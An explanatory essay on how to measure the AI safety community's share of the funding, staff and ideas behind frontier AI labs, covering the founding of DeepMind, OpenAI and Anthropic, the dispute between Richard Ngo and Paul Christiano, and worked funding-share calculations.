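# Measuring the AI safety community's share of the money, talent and ideas behind AI progress

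## Why people ask how much the safety community contributed to AI progress

The AI safety community is a loose group of people and organisations that say they work on artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce the risk of it causing a catastrophe. They mainly worry that AI systems may come to outperform people at most things while pursuing goals nobody intended, and some of them consider human extinction a real possibility. Much of the community grew out of two overlapping movements, the rationalists and the effective altruists. The rationalists gathered in the late 2000s around the web forum LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how a person's money or career can do the most good, and many of them settled on reducing AI risk.

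Members of this community also helped to found, fund and staff frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Three of these labs, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), OpenAI and Anthropic, have each had people in senior posts who feared what the technology might become. Members have argued for years about how much the community sped up AI progress. In August 2026 Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, published the essay *What just happened?*, in which he argues that the community played a very large role and asks its members to face that.

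### Safety work, capabilities work and the inputs to progress

Safety work aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable or well-intentioned. Alignment, the branch that comes up most in this dispute, aims to make a system pursue the goals its designers intended. Capabilities work makes AI systems able to do more, whatever the motive behind it.

A contributor to *Alignment and capabilities*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists cheaper and faster chips as examples of pure capabilities progress, along with CUDA and PyTorch, the software tools programmers use to build neural networks and run them on those chips. But the contributor points out that the line between alignment and capabilities depends on how "capabilities" is defined. If it covers anything that makes an AI more useful to a person or a company, then alignment is itself a kind of capabilities work, because a system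 that does what its user wants is more useful than one that does not. The contributor thinks alignment is a very small part of capabilities work, and that judgement is one of the main points of disagreement.

AI progress draws on money, people and ideas. Money mostly buys computing power. A modern AI system is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values. Training repeatedly adjusts those values to fit examples. More computing power allows a larger network and more examples. According to Ngo, OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, on 10,000 specialised processors.

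Skilled AI researchers are scarce enough to have a visible price. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two graduate students trained a network that recognised everyday objects accurately enough to surprise other scientists, and then put themselves up for auction. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, reports that Google won the auction at $44 million while the bids were still rising.

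Ideas, such as a better way to design or train a network, are harder to value. Anyone can easily copy a published idea, and later users may not know where it came from.

For each of these inputs, one can in principle calculate an input share, which is the amount the safety community supplied divided by the total.

### How the three labs began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the brain can do. Metz and colleagues report that all three had some connection to Yudkowsky. Ngo recalls that Legg had been an early participant on LessWrong and had given talks on the dangers of AGI. The founders needed an investor at a time when few people were interested in AI, and venture capitalist Peter Thiel's firm put in £1.4 million.

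The community's part in that meeting is well attested, though accounts of it differ a little. Remmelt (2023), in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, credits the Singularity Summit, a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), with giving Hassabis and Legg their chance to pitch to Thiel. Metz and colleagues don't mention the summit. They write that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and that Hassabis, who had spent a year preparing, approached Thiel at a cocktail party in Thiel's house and began by talking about chess. The two versions are compatible. JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine profile, describes Hassabis speaking at a conference beside San Francisco Bay in August 2010 about ways to build AGI, and the company was at work by that autumn.

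Remmelt also lists "seed" investments in DeepMind by Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, and by Elon Musk, but neither invested that early. Tallinn's fund joined in the second and third rounds, and Musk first met Hassabis about two years after Thiel invested. Over lunch at Musk's rocket company SpaceX, Hassabis remarked that a colony on Mars would be no refuge if superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk, who had not thought of that, soon bought a stake.

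The usual story about the community's part in OpenAI is weaker. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015, with Hassabis and Legg on the organising committee. Musk and all three founders of DeepMind attended, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a notice on LessWrong. They then signed an open letter asking for more research on robust and beneficial AI. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the other signatories. Musk gave $10 million for a safety research programme, which the Future of Life Institute announced in its *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). OpenAI began later that year.

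The evidence does not show that the conference contributed to OpenAI's founding, although safety concerns certainly did. Remmelt includes the conference among the community's indirect contributions because Musk attended and afterwards co-founded OpenAI, but that establishes only the order of events. The public record of the conversations is thin because the organisers admitted no journalists and asked participants not to repeat what others had said. Metz and colleagues give a different account of OpenAI's origin. At Musk's birthday party in July 2015, Larry Page, then head of Google, called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital forms of life. A few weeks later Musk dined with several researchers and Sam Altman, who ran an incubator for start-ups, and OpenAI came out of that dinner. The reporters say Musk was motivated by alarm at Page's view of AI and anger at having lost DeepMind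 to Google.

The community's firmer links to OpenAI are through people and a grant. Dario Amodei, a researcher with ties to effective altruism, was there at the start and later led the work on GPT-3. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the same movement, gave OpenAI a grant that came with a board seat. The community was always divided over the company, and Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among rationalists, objected to it early on.

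Anthropic is the clearest case of the three. After OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, Amodei thought the company was becoming too commercial. He and other researchers tried to persuade the board to remove Altman, failed, and left. In 2021 about 15 of them set up Anthropic to build AI "with very tight controls", as Metz and colleagues put it. Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, both long-standing funders of safety work, were early investors. Amazon and Google invested far more two years later.

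### The dispute

Ngo bases his case on what safety researchers did once they were inside the labs, rather than on the founding stories. He writes that from about 2015 the field moved from theory to experiments on real neural networks, under a plan to advance alignment faster than capabilities. Researchers came to justify projects by their expected effect on the world. They argued that safety research needed stronger models to work on, that progress now would leave less room for a sudden leap later, or that a rival would build the same technology anyway. Each argument depends on a guess about what would otherwise have happened, and Ngo thinks such guesses are so easy to adjust that people used them to approve whatever they already wanted to do.

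Ngo gives a history for each lab. At OpenAI, Amodei pushed for larger language models, and a significant part of his case was that alignment research needed a model able to hold a real conversation about human values. DeepMind's leaders were more interested in agents that learn inside simulated worlds, but the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI, argued for language models and began work on the lab's first large one. In its first paper, Anthropic set out to train a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, which meant building the assistant first. Ngo finds it absurd to describe that as tackling alignment directly. Safety researchers at all three labs also worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. RLHF helped turn raw language models into chatbots.

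Ngo calls this "pessimization", a tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goal. He says he is not confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world, but he is confident that people who pessimize should not hold great power. In the discussion below the essay, he writes that the community's rationalisations "drove an enormous proportion of total capabilities work", though he gives no figure.

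People with quite different sympathies have also thought the influence was large. In *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen quotes a passage by Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace of LessWrong. They credit the rationalist, effective altruist and alignment circles with a substantial role in founding all three labs, and wish the labs did not exist. Cowen finds the influence "truly remarkable" and congratulates them on it. Two recent books, Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, also describe safety arguments that ended up fuelling the race. Ngo cites both as support but thinks each is only partly right. Mallaby names Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, among those who favoured aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported enlarging GPT-2, the model before GPT-3.

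Christiano is also the best-known holder of the opposite view. A pioneer of RLHF, he has long argued that alignment researchers' incidental contributions to capabilities are a small part of the total, and he thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without RLHF. Several replies to Ngo give this view some support. One commenter observes that if everyone worried about AI had stayed away from capabilities, Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory, the chip maker Nvidia and many academics would still have carried on, but more slowly. Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, accepts many of Ngo's examples but adds that developers compete on intelligence far more than on alignment, and that very capable models sell even when they are not well aligned. A longer response, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), argues that the community had too little power to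 steer the industry by holding back. It points out that the three labs had only a small lead, since in July 2024 an open model from Meta was one point behind Anthropic's best on a standard index of capabilities.

Ngo responds to the claim that others would have done the same work. He argues that in 2022, the people most likely to build something like ChatGPT if OpenAI had not were at DeepMind and Anthropic, and that many of them were also safety researchers who told themselves that others would do it anyway. If he is right, each person's excuse depended on other people in the safety community doing the work.

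Ngo's and Christiano's main claims could both be correct. A group might supply a small fraction of the money and labour and still bring the decisive step forward by years, or supply a large fraction and change little because others were ready to supply the same things. Neither man has offered a measurement of the safety community's share.

### What a number would be for

One commenter on Ngo's essay thanked him for a first attempt and asked for an accounting of the harm done by speeding up the AI race, with "numbers instead of just vibes". Earlier in the exchange, a member of a Prague research group had complained that nobody rewards researchers for the capabilities ideas they choose not to publish. The commenter thought it might be easier to charge people for the damage they do, as a pollution tax does. Ngo doubts that anyone can reliably evaluate the counterfactuals that a full accounting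 would need.

People already make decisions that depend on the answer, such as Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. In the comments on Remmelt's post, Nick Laing suggests that the grant could have done net harm if it contributed even 0.001 per cent to the speed of the race. Ryan Greenblatt replies that a race 0.001 per cent faster would be well worth it for an OpenAI 5 per cent more focused on alignment. He also thinks the true acceleration was far larger, and that it came from the safety-minded staff who went to work there, while the money mattered little. Both men use invented percentages because they had no others. Career advice has the same gap. Marks writes that he follows much the same policy as Christiano did, and that he would change course if someone showed him that Christiano's choices had made things worse.

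A usable accounting has to start by defining its terms, because the result can depend on them. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) reported about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, in a company of roughly 400 people. A count of everyone there who had entered the field out of concern about AI would have been higher, because some of them worked on products. The next step is to count money and people against a stated total, and to trace each idea from the paper where it first appeared to the systems that later used it.

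The resulting shares measure inputs. Working out the effect of those inputs on the pace of progress requires estimating how much an extra dollar or researcher adds, and how much of the same work others would have done or funded anyway. The last step is attribution, the division of credit or blame. Counting inputs cannot settle it when several parties were each necessary to the same result.

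## Deciding who counts as the safety community and what total to compare with

Calculating an input share requires a rule for who belongs to the safety community and a total to compare with, such as all investment in AI or all the staff of the frontier labs, over a specified period. People who argue about the community's influence rarely state these choices, though they can change the result substantially.

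### Who belongs

The rule closest to ordinary usage counts people who say they work on AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe, whatever their job involves. It suits this dispute because Ngo's complaint is about people who built stronger models for the sake of safety. But the rule would include anyone who claims this motive, sincerely or not. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, which Cowen quoted, Habryka and Pace (2023) explain why their organisation, Lightcone, closed its Berkeley office for people working on AI risk and related causes. Habryka suspects that some researchers present the same work as both alignment and capabilities because it wins them credit, especially with effective altruists. Pace writes that many newcomers were looking for an interesting, well-paid job among "nice nerds". The rule would also miss people who never stated their reasons publicly.

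Job titles are easier to check. OpenAI's scalable alignment team made up just under 2 per cent of the company in 2023. But counting by title leaves out Dario Amodei, who led the work on GPT-3 partly for the sake of alignment, and the dispute is over the influence of people like him. A count by title therefore works best as a rough lower estimate.

Because money also leaves records, one could count every person or organisation that runs on money from safety funders. This rule is circular for the funders themselves, since someone must first decide which funders are safety funders. It also counts spending that has little to do with AI progress. For example, in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lightcone explains that it had bought a run-down hotel to turn into a retreat venue, office and community space.

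The last rule counts people by their social ties, such as attending the community's gatherings, sharing its houses and offices, and getting its invitations. It picks up influence that payrolls and grant records miss. Pace describes how Lightcone used a similar rule to decide who could use its office. The team invited people whose work on existential risk it respected, and people and organisations in good standing with effective altruism. Good standing could mean widely read research, or major funding from Open Philanthropy or the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The team kept out people who would drive others away or who had broken important norms. In the final year Pace chose mostly by good standing, and had come to doubt that many of the people admitted that way were there because they cared about ethics. The team estimates that 500 to 600 people used the office, including guests and people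 who came to parties. A social rule has no clear cutoff, so whoever does the counting has to decide how much contact is enough.

Five cases show how far the rules disagree.

| | Stated motive | Source of funding | Job title | Social ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Yes, in 2015 | Circular: a funder | No | Some |
| Jaan Tallinn | Yes | Circular: a funder | No | Yes |
| Shane Legg | In part | In small part | No | Yes, early on |
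| John Schulman | Clearly from 2024 | In small part | In 2024 | Unclear |
| Anthropic engineer with no link to the community | No | Yes, at first | No | No |

Musk's alarm about AI in 2015 meets the motive rule, but in 2023 he founded xAI, a competing lab. If Musk were classified only once, in 2015, all of his spending on xAI would count as the safety community's. Tallinn is easier to classify because his motive and ties are both long-standing. But his investments in DeepMind and Anthropic paid for capabilities work as well as safety work, so a count of money spent on safety research would leave them out.

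Legg feared AGI earlier than almost anyone in the field and co-founded a company to build it. Whether that meets the motive rule depends on whether fearing a technology is the same as working on it to make it safe. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped lead the work that produced ChatGPT and took charge of alignment research there in 2024. Schulman moved to Anthropic that August, saying the aim was to focus more on alignment, and left about six months later. A list of members drawn up that autumn would wrongly apply the motive stated in 2024 to a decade of earlier work.

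The engineer took the job for the pay and the technical problems, and counts as an outsider by motive, title and ties. Under the funding rule, the answer depends on the date. Investors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz provided much of the salary early on, but very little of it after Amazon and Google had invested far more.

Stated motive seems the best main rule for deciding which people count, provided they stated it at the time of the work. A count by job title can be reported alongside it as the low estimate. Money can also be classified by motive, based on why the investor or donor gave it.

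### What total to compare with

The widest possible total is all investment in AI, or everyone who works on it. It includes everything, from the chips and programming tools that every lab depends on to a great deal of work that nobody in this dispute has in mind, such as ranking advertisements and spotting card fraud. Almost any group's share of that total would look small. Even OpenAI as a whole was a small part of AI by this measure in 2020, the year of GPT-3.

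Restricting the total to frontier labs brings it closer to what people are arguing about, but it relies on hindsight, because nobody knew in 2015 which companies would lead. Someone who picks the leaders afterwards will pick three labs that had safety-minded people from the start, and may leave out Facebook's AI laboratory, the universities and Nvidia, all of which contributed to the three labs' work.

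Measuring the safety community's share of one lab on one date gives a figure that an outsider can check, but whoever is counting can choose the lab and date. The share at OpenAI in 2023 was below 2 per cent if only one team, identified by its title, is counted. At Anthropic's founding, it would probably be close to 100 per cent if people are counted by motive.

The narrowest total covers only people who took AGI seriously at the time. A good argument for using it is that when DeepMind began in 2010, hardly anyone would work on AGI or pay for it, so a handful of willing people may have mattered more than thousands of specialists in other parts of machine learning. But it is hard to tell years later who took AGI seriously, and almost everyone in the safety community did, so the community is guaranteed a large share of this small group.

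The community can lower its own share of this total by persuading people. Ngo writes that it ended up convincing several of the most influential AI researchers that AGI is dangerous. If such a researcher starts to take AGI seriously as a result but still doesn't work on AI for safety's sake, they join the people who take AGI seriously without joining the community, and the community's share falls.

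The choice of time period matters most for money. Spending on AI has grown so fast that the last year or two dominate any running total, so the community's share of all spending since 2010 is close to its share of recent spending, and early contributions barely affect it. Calculating a separate share for each year avoids this and also shows when the community's share was largest. People can similarly be counted in person-years, so that someone who spent six months at a lab counts for less than someone who spent ten years there.

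### How the alignment field spends its effort

In one of the Lightcone messages, from October 2022, Habryka claims that a large fraction of alignment researchers mainly want to make alignment "seem legit" rather than solve it. People in the comments then argued about the field's make-up, not its share of AI progress, but they faced the same problems of definition and gave numbers.

Thomas, a commenter, sorted the field organisation by organisation and put 10 to 20 per cent of it in the "make legit" camp. Habryka replied that the camp had about 70 per cent of the field, going by funding and full-time staff, and counted all of DeepMind's safety work as part of it. Rohin, a safety researcher at DeepMind, called that "pretty wild". He estimated that about 10 per cent of the effort of DeepMind's two alignment teams belonged there, or 20 per cent during a project on goal misgeneralisation, in which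 a system learns a goal its designers didn't intend.

Another commenter suggested that Thomas and Habryka were counting different people as part of the field. The fraction of the field that does meaningful work depends on whether the total includes everyone who ever received an AI safety grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, or only those who went on to produce research. It also depends on whether the total includes all of Anthropic's capabilities staff, or only the effective altruists among them. Thomas probably had a narrow group in mind. Habryka, who had helped award the fund's grants, was thinking of the many PhD students it supported.

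The commenter guessed that unstated assumptions like this explained roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the difference. The two estimates are 50 to 60 percentage points apart, so the denominator would account for 5 to 18 points, and at least 35 points would need another explanation.

Much of the remainder probably comes from the numerator. Rohin had estimated how the teams spent their effort, while Habryka said the claim was about "the balance of motivations, not the total balance of work". Asked in effect to estimate motivation, Rohin didn't know how to define the measure but guessed between 10 and 50 per cent. Rohin's estimate for the same teams therefore went from about 10 per cent to possibly several times that when the measure changed from effort to motivation. The phrase "seem legit" was also vague. One participant had taken it to mean chasing status, and Habryka confirmed that it also covered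 explaining to other AI researchers why alignment matters, which most people would consider respectable.

These were guesses by insiders, and the highest was at least three times the lowest. Measuring the community's share of AI progress requires both a fixed unit (people, hours or money) and a list of members.

### Whether founding a lab is capabilities work

A separate exchange on LessWrong was about what belongs in the total. One participant argued that safety researchers are a small share of the people who advance capabilities but a much larger share of those who do safety research. A project's effect on safety therefore probably matters more than its effect on capabilities, the participant concluded, unless it has no plausible way of making AI safer. An opponent replied that OpenAI and Anthropic alone account for a huge share of the past decade's progress, and that both are closely tied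 to safety researchers.

The defender of the small share then offered a way to fit the two claims together. Most machine learning researchers used not to take AGI seriously. The community did a fairly small part of all capabilities work, but a considerably larger part of the work done by people who believed in AGI, and that is how it came to help create the AGI labs. In symbols, let *C* be all capabilities work, *B* the part that believers in AGI did, and *S* the part that believers in the safety community did. Then

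*S/C* = (*S/B*) × (*B/C*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that believers did 5 per cent of all capabilities work and the community did 60 per cent of the believers' part. The community then did 3 per cent of the total. The defender also used the argument to predict that one more person joining the field out of concern for safety would speed up progress much less than such a person once did, because many researchers at the labs now take AGI seriously.

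The opponent disagreed that believers are all alike, arguing that many researchers talk about AGI now because it has become socially acceptable, while those who think for themselves about advanced AI do more to accelerate it because they lay out a conceptual road map. The opponent also counted helping to create AGI labs as capabilities work, and said that with this included, the community did "a very significant fraction" of the decade's total.

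Starting a frontier lab clearly advances capabilities, and a count limited to research papers would miss it. The opponent doesn't say how much to count for it. About 15 people founded Anthropic, and their labour in doing so hardly changes a total for the whole industry. The share becomes a very significant fraction only if the founders also get credit for what the lab did afterwards, including the work of engineers who joined later and had no interest in safety. Counting those engineers as outsiders too would then count their work twice. Amazon and Google could also claim part of that output, since they paid for much of it. An input share should therefore credit the founders only with their own time and money. Adding up inputs can't show how much of a lab's later output would have existed without its founders.

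### Introductions and endorsements

Some contributions have no obvious unit. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel in a few minutes, and Thiel then invested £1.4 million. Counting the introduction as labour gives it almost no value, while counting it as £1.4 million duplicates Thiel's investment, which is already in the accounts. There is also no total to compare it with, because nobody keeps a list of all the introductions that led to money for AI companies.

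Endorsements raise the same problem more diffusely. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good, has recommended jobs at the big labs. In the discussion under *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, one commenter asks whether this gives the labs a "Halo Effect", improving their brands through association with the charity, and whether the benefit of having safety-minded people inside the labs outweighs that. A further comment objects that the charity was promoting non-safety roles as career steps and so helping the labs grow commercially.

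Part of this can be counted. If the charity knows who took jobs through its listings, those people belong in the staff count on the same terms as everyone else, and the listings need no separate entry. Measuring the reputational benefit of an endorsement would require finding out how many applicants, customers or investors had a higher opinion of a lab because of it, and by now few of them would remember. Introductions and endorsements are therefore best kept in a separate list, with dates, names and the evidence for each, but no estimate of their size. As a result, every input share will leave out a kind of influence in which the community may have been unusually strong.

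### A group of 100

An invented example shows how much the definitions alone can change the safety community's measured share. Suppose AI has 100 researchers in some year. Seventy work at universities and ordinary technology companies, 18 at frontier lab A, and 12 at frontier lab B, which started with money from safety funders.

- Three have safety jobs, two of them at B and one at A.
- Nine people, including those three, say they work on AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Six are at B, two at A and one at a university.
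- Twelve have social ties to the community: the same nine, plus two more at B and one more at A.
- Safety funders pay for all 12 people at B and for two university researchers, one of whom is among the nine.
- Sixteen take AGI seriously: the 12 with social ties, three others at A, and one university researcher with no safety funding.

Each figure below is the number of members inside the chosen total, divided by that total.

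| Rule for membership | All 100 | Labs A and B (30) | Lab B (12) | Believers in AGI (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job title | 3% | 10% | 17% | 19% |
| Stated motive | 9% | 27% | 50% | 56% |
| Social ties | 12% | 37% | 67% | 75% |
| Source of funding | 14% | 40% | 100% | 56% |

One person could report that the community supplied 3 per cent of the researchers and another that it supplied 56 per cent, and both could have calculated correctly. The figure for Lab B is 100 per cent by definition, and it includes four people with no motive, title or ties connecting them to the community.

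Crediting the community with everyone at B, because it helped to create the lab, changes the figures again. Adding the three people outside B who share the motive brings the community's total to 15 of the 100. Within the two labs, its share is 14 of 30, or 47 per cent, compared with 27 per cent when counting by motive alone.

Another adjustment weights people by how much their work might matter. If each researcher at a frontier lab advances AI ten times as much as one elsewhere, the total becomes 370 units of work (300 from the labs and 70 from everyone else). The nine people with the motive supply 81 of those units, or 22 per cent, compared with 9 per cent in the plain head count.

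The community's share of a lab can depend heavily on the date of the count. Suppose that over the next two years Lab B hires 48 people who have no connection with the community, and nobody leaves. The six who came to make AI safer would fall from half of the lab's 12 staff to a tenth of its 60.

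## Counting the money

Two ratios are easy to confuse. The first is the safety-linked money that went into the labs divided by all the money that went into them, and it bears on how much the safety community added to AI progress. The second is what philanthropists spend on AI safety in a year divided by what the industry spends on AI in the same year, and it measures how neglected safety is. The same dollar can count in the numerator of the first and the denominator of the second. When Jaan Tallinn bought shares in Anthropic, he added to the safety-linked money in a lab, and that money became industry spending once Anthropic spent it.

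Money is safety-linked if whoever chose to give it did so at least partly to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### Money that arrived, counted once

Announced sums can be far larger than the money a lab receives. OpenAI started in late 2015 as a nonprofit with an announced commitment of $1 billion. Two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk urged them to name a much larger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever others did not provide, according to an email that OpenAI (2024) published during a legal dispute with him. TechStory, citing tax filings, puts total donations to the nonprofit from its founding through 2021 at $133.2 million. YC Research, one of the announced backers, gave nothing. Dividing a donor's gift by the promised $1 billion would therefore understate that donor's share of the donations by a factor of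 more than seven.

Promised investments can also be counted twice. In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and sold more to seven technology companies, including about $10 billion to Google and $2.5 billion to the chip maker AMD. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that both purchases counted towards financing the two companies had already promised, so adding the purchases to the earlier promises would count about $12.5 billion twice.

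A lab gains nothing when one investor sells shares to another. Anthropic (2026) reports that its public offering raised about $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders who sold shares received the rest.

Market value doesn't measure the money put into a lab either, because it reflects what buyers expect the company to earn. The lab can't spend it on processors. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts Anthropic's value at around $1.1 trillion the day after trading began. That is more than four times the total investors had paid into it. *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a target valuation of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI.

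Finally, one gift can have two announcements. Open Philanthropy (2017) and Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, each announced the same $30 million grant to OpenAI.

### DeepMind's missing amounts

The £1.4 million investment in DeepMind by Peter Thiel's firm is documented, but Remmelt lists later investments by Tallinn and Musk without saying how much they invested. The AI safety community's share of the money can't be calculated without those amounts.

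It is clearer how the safety community's share of DeepMind's funding changed than how large it was. The share was zero in the first round, unless one counts Thiel's firm as a safety funder, and rose when Tallinn and Musk invested. Google bought the company in 2014 and began funding it, and the early investors' share of the total shrank every year after that. Google DeepMind has no capital total of its own for 2026, because it is a division of Google.

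### Who paid for OpenAI's years as a charity

The OpenAI grant is much better documented. Open Philanthropy recommended it in March 2017, at $10 million a year for three years. Musk later sued OpenAI, arguing that it had betrayed the charity he gave to. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI in 2026. The trial put a good deal of the nonprofit's finances on record.

Brockman testified that donors gave the nonprofit less than $150 million in all, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. OpenAI says it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Both statements fit the $133.2 million in the tax filings. The grant was therefore between 20 and 23 per cent of everything OpenAI raised as a charity.

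That range leaves out Musk, who gave more. His lawyer put the contribution at $38 million during the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. His money also counts under the motive rule, and including it raises the safety-linked share of OpenAI's funding in its charitable years from 23 to 51 per cent, so the estimate depends heavily on how one classifies him.

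Even the higher figure may be slightly low. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running report on the trial, lists Alameda Research among the major donors of 2018 but gives no amount. Alameda was the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who also ran FTX.

According to the same report, OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and raised just under $50 million. If Open Philanthropy's $10 million for that year arrived on schedule, it made up about a fifth of the year's donations, close to Open Philanthropy's share of donations over the whole period.

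Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that it often hesitates to provide too much of any one organisation's budget, but was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's. It was less comfortable about some other groups it funded in the field, which relied more heavily on its money.

### Anthropic's first two rounds

People worried about catastrophe supplied most of Anthropic's early capital. In May 2021 the company announced that it had raised $124 million in its Series A, a young company's first large sale of shares to investors (Anthropic, 2021). Tallinn led the round, joined by Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, James McClave, Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and others. The company didn't publish what each of them paid, so the share from safety-linked investors is uncertain.

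Anthropic's next round, a $580 million Series B in 2022, is easier to divide. Bankman-Fried led it, and Remmelt puts FTX's investment at $500 million, or 86 per cent of the round. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, and two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested. Anthropic had around 40 staff then and planned to spend the money on infrastructure for large experiments.

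The two rounds totalled $704 million, and FTX alone supplied 71 per cent of it. The full safety-linked share is between 71 and 100 per cent.

Both ends of the range include FTX's investment in Anthropic. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing from FTX's customers, whose reasons for depositing money had nothing to do with AI. The investment still counts under the motive rule because Bankman-Fried chose where the money went. A count based on whose money it was could reasonably leave it out, and the share could then fall below 30 per cent. After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators began selling the stake. The buyers' money went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic received nothing more.

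### How the share shrinks

The safety-linked sums stayed fixed while the totals grew. Courthouse News reports that Microsoft put its first $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, and Bloomberg Government puts the total from 2019 to 2023 at $13 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a further round of $122 billion in 2026.

| Money counted for OpenAI | Running total | Open Philanthropy's $30m | With Musk's $38m |
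|---|---|---|---|
| Donations to the nonprofit | $133m | 23% | 51% |
| Plus Microsoft's first investment, 2019 | $1.13bn | 2.6% | 6.0% |
| Plus the rest of Microsoft's money to 2023 | $13.1bn | 0.23% | 0.52% |
| Plus the 2026 round | $135bn | 0.022% | 0.050% |

The totals leave out OpenAI's other investors and any rounds between 2023 and 2026, so the percentages in the last three rows are upper limits. Even so, the grant's share falls about a thousandfold.

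A grant's share can fall abruptly. At the start of 2019, nearly two years after the grant and before Microsoft invested, the grant was still more than a fifth of what OpenAI had raised. By the end of that year it was less than 3 per cent. Moving the cutoff by a few months can therefore change a "share after two years" ninefold.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, puts the money Anthropic raised before its public offering at $141 billion. The offering and the private sale added $117.6 billion.

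| Money counted for Anthropic | Running total | FTX's $500m alone | All of the first two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two rounds, 2021–22 | $704m | 71% | 100% |
| Plus one round in March 2025 | $4.2bn | 12% | 17% |
| Everything before the public offering | $141bn | 0.35% | 0.50% |
| Everything after it | $259bn | 0.19% | 0.27% |

The last column is an upper limit, because it counts every investor in the first two rounds as safety-linked. The second row adds only a $3.5 billion round led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed and leaves out what Amazon and Google had already invested, so the true shares in early 2025 were lower.

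Amazon and Google came in about two years after Anthropic's founding. If outsiders have put in *x* billion dollars, the ceiling on the safety-linked share is

0.704 / (0.704 + *x*).

The first $1 billion from outside lowers the ceiling to 41 per cent, and a total of $5 billion lowers it to 12 per cent. Most of the fall therefore happened long before the enormous funding rounds of 2026.

These percentages suit different purposes. The share at the time of the investment is the one to use for judging whether safety-minded funders could have set conditions on a young lab, or hurt it by walking away. Tallinn and FTX had that sort of influence at Anthropic in 2022. The share two years later suggests how soon other investors were willing to invest. A steep fall could mean that they had been willing all along, or that the early money had produced something they wanted to buy, and the percentage alone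 doesn't show which. The 2026 figure describes who funds AI now. Quoting 0.27 per cent as proof that the community never mattered to Anthropic would be a mistake, as would quoting 71 per cent as a description of who funds the company today.

The first two rounds make up a larger share if we count only the money Anthropic has used. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised when it filed its prospectus. If so, it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money, and the first two rounds could be as much as 7 per cent of that, or fourteen times their share of the money raised. Cash still in the bank did not pay for the models Anthropic had built by then, so 7 per cent is arguably the better figure for past progress. But it leaves out revenue from customers, which also pays for research. That revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter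 of 2026 alone, about 24 times the first two rounds combined.

Five of the seven companies in Anthropic's private share sale already sell it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, Zinner notes. Broadcom, for example, bought about $1 billion of shares and stood to be paid for equipment it supplies. Some of the invested money therefore goes back to the investors. It still pays for computers, so it belongs in the total, but it is weaker evidence of outside confidence in the company than the same amount from a pension fund would be.

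### What Open Philanthropy got for its grant

According to its notice, Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly to form a partnership with OpenAI rather than to fund research, and considered the benefit of the money itself secondary. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if world-changing AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk.

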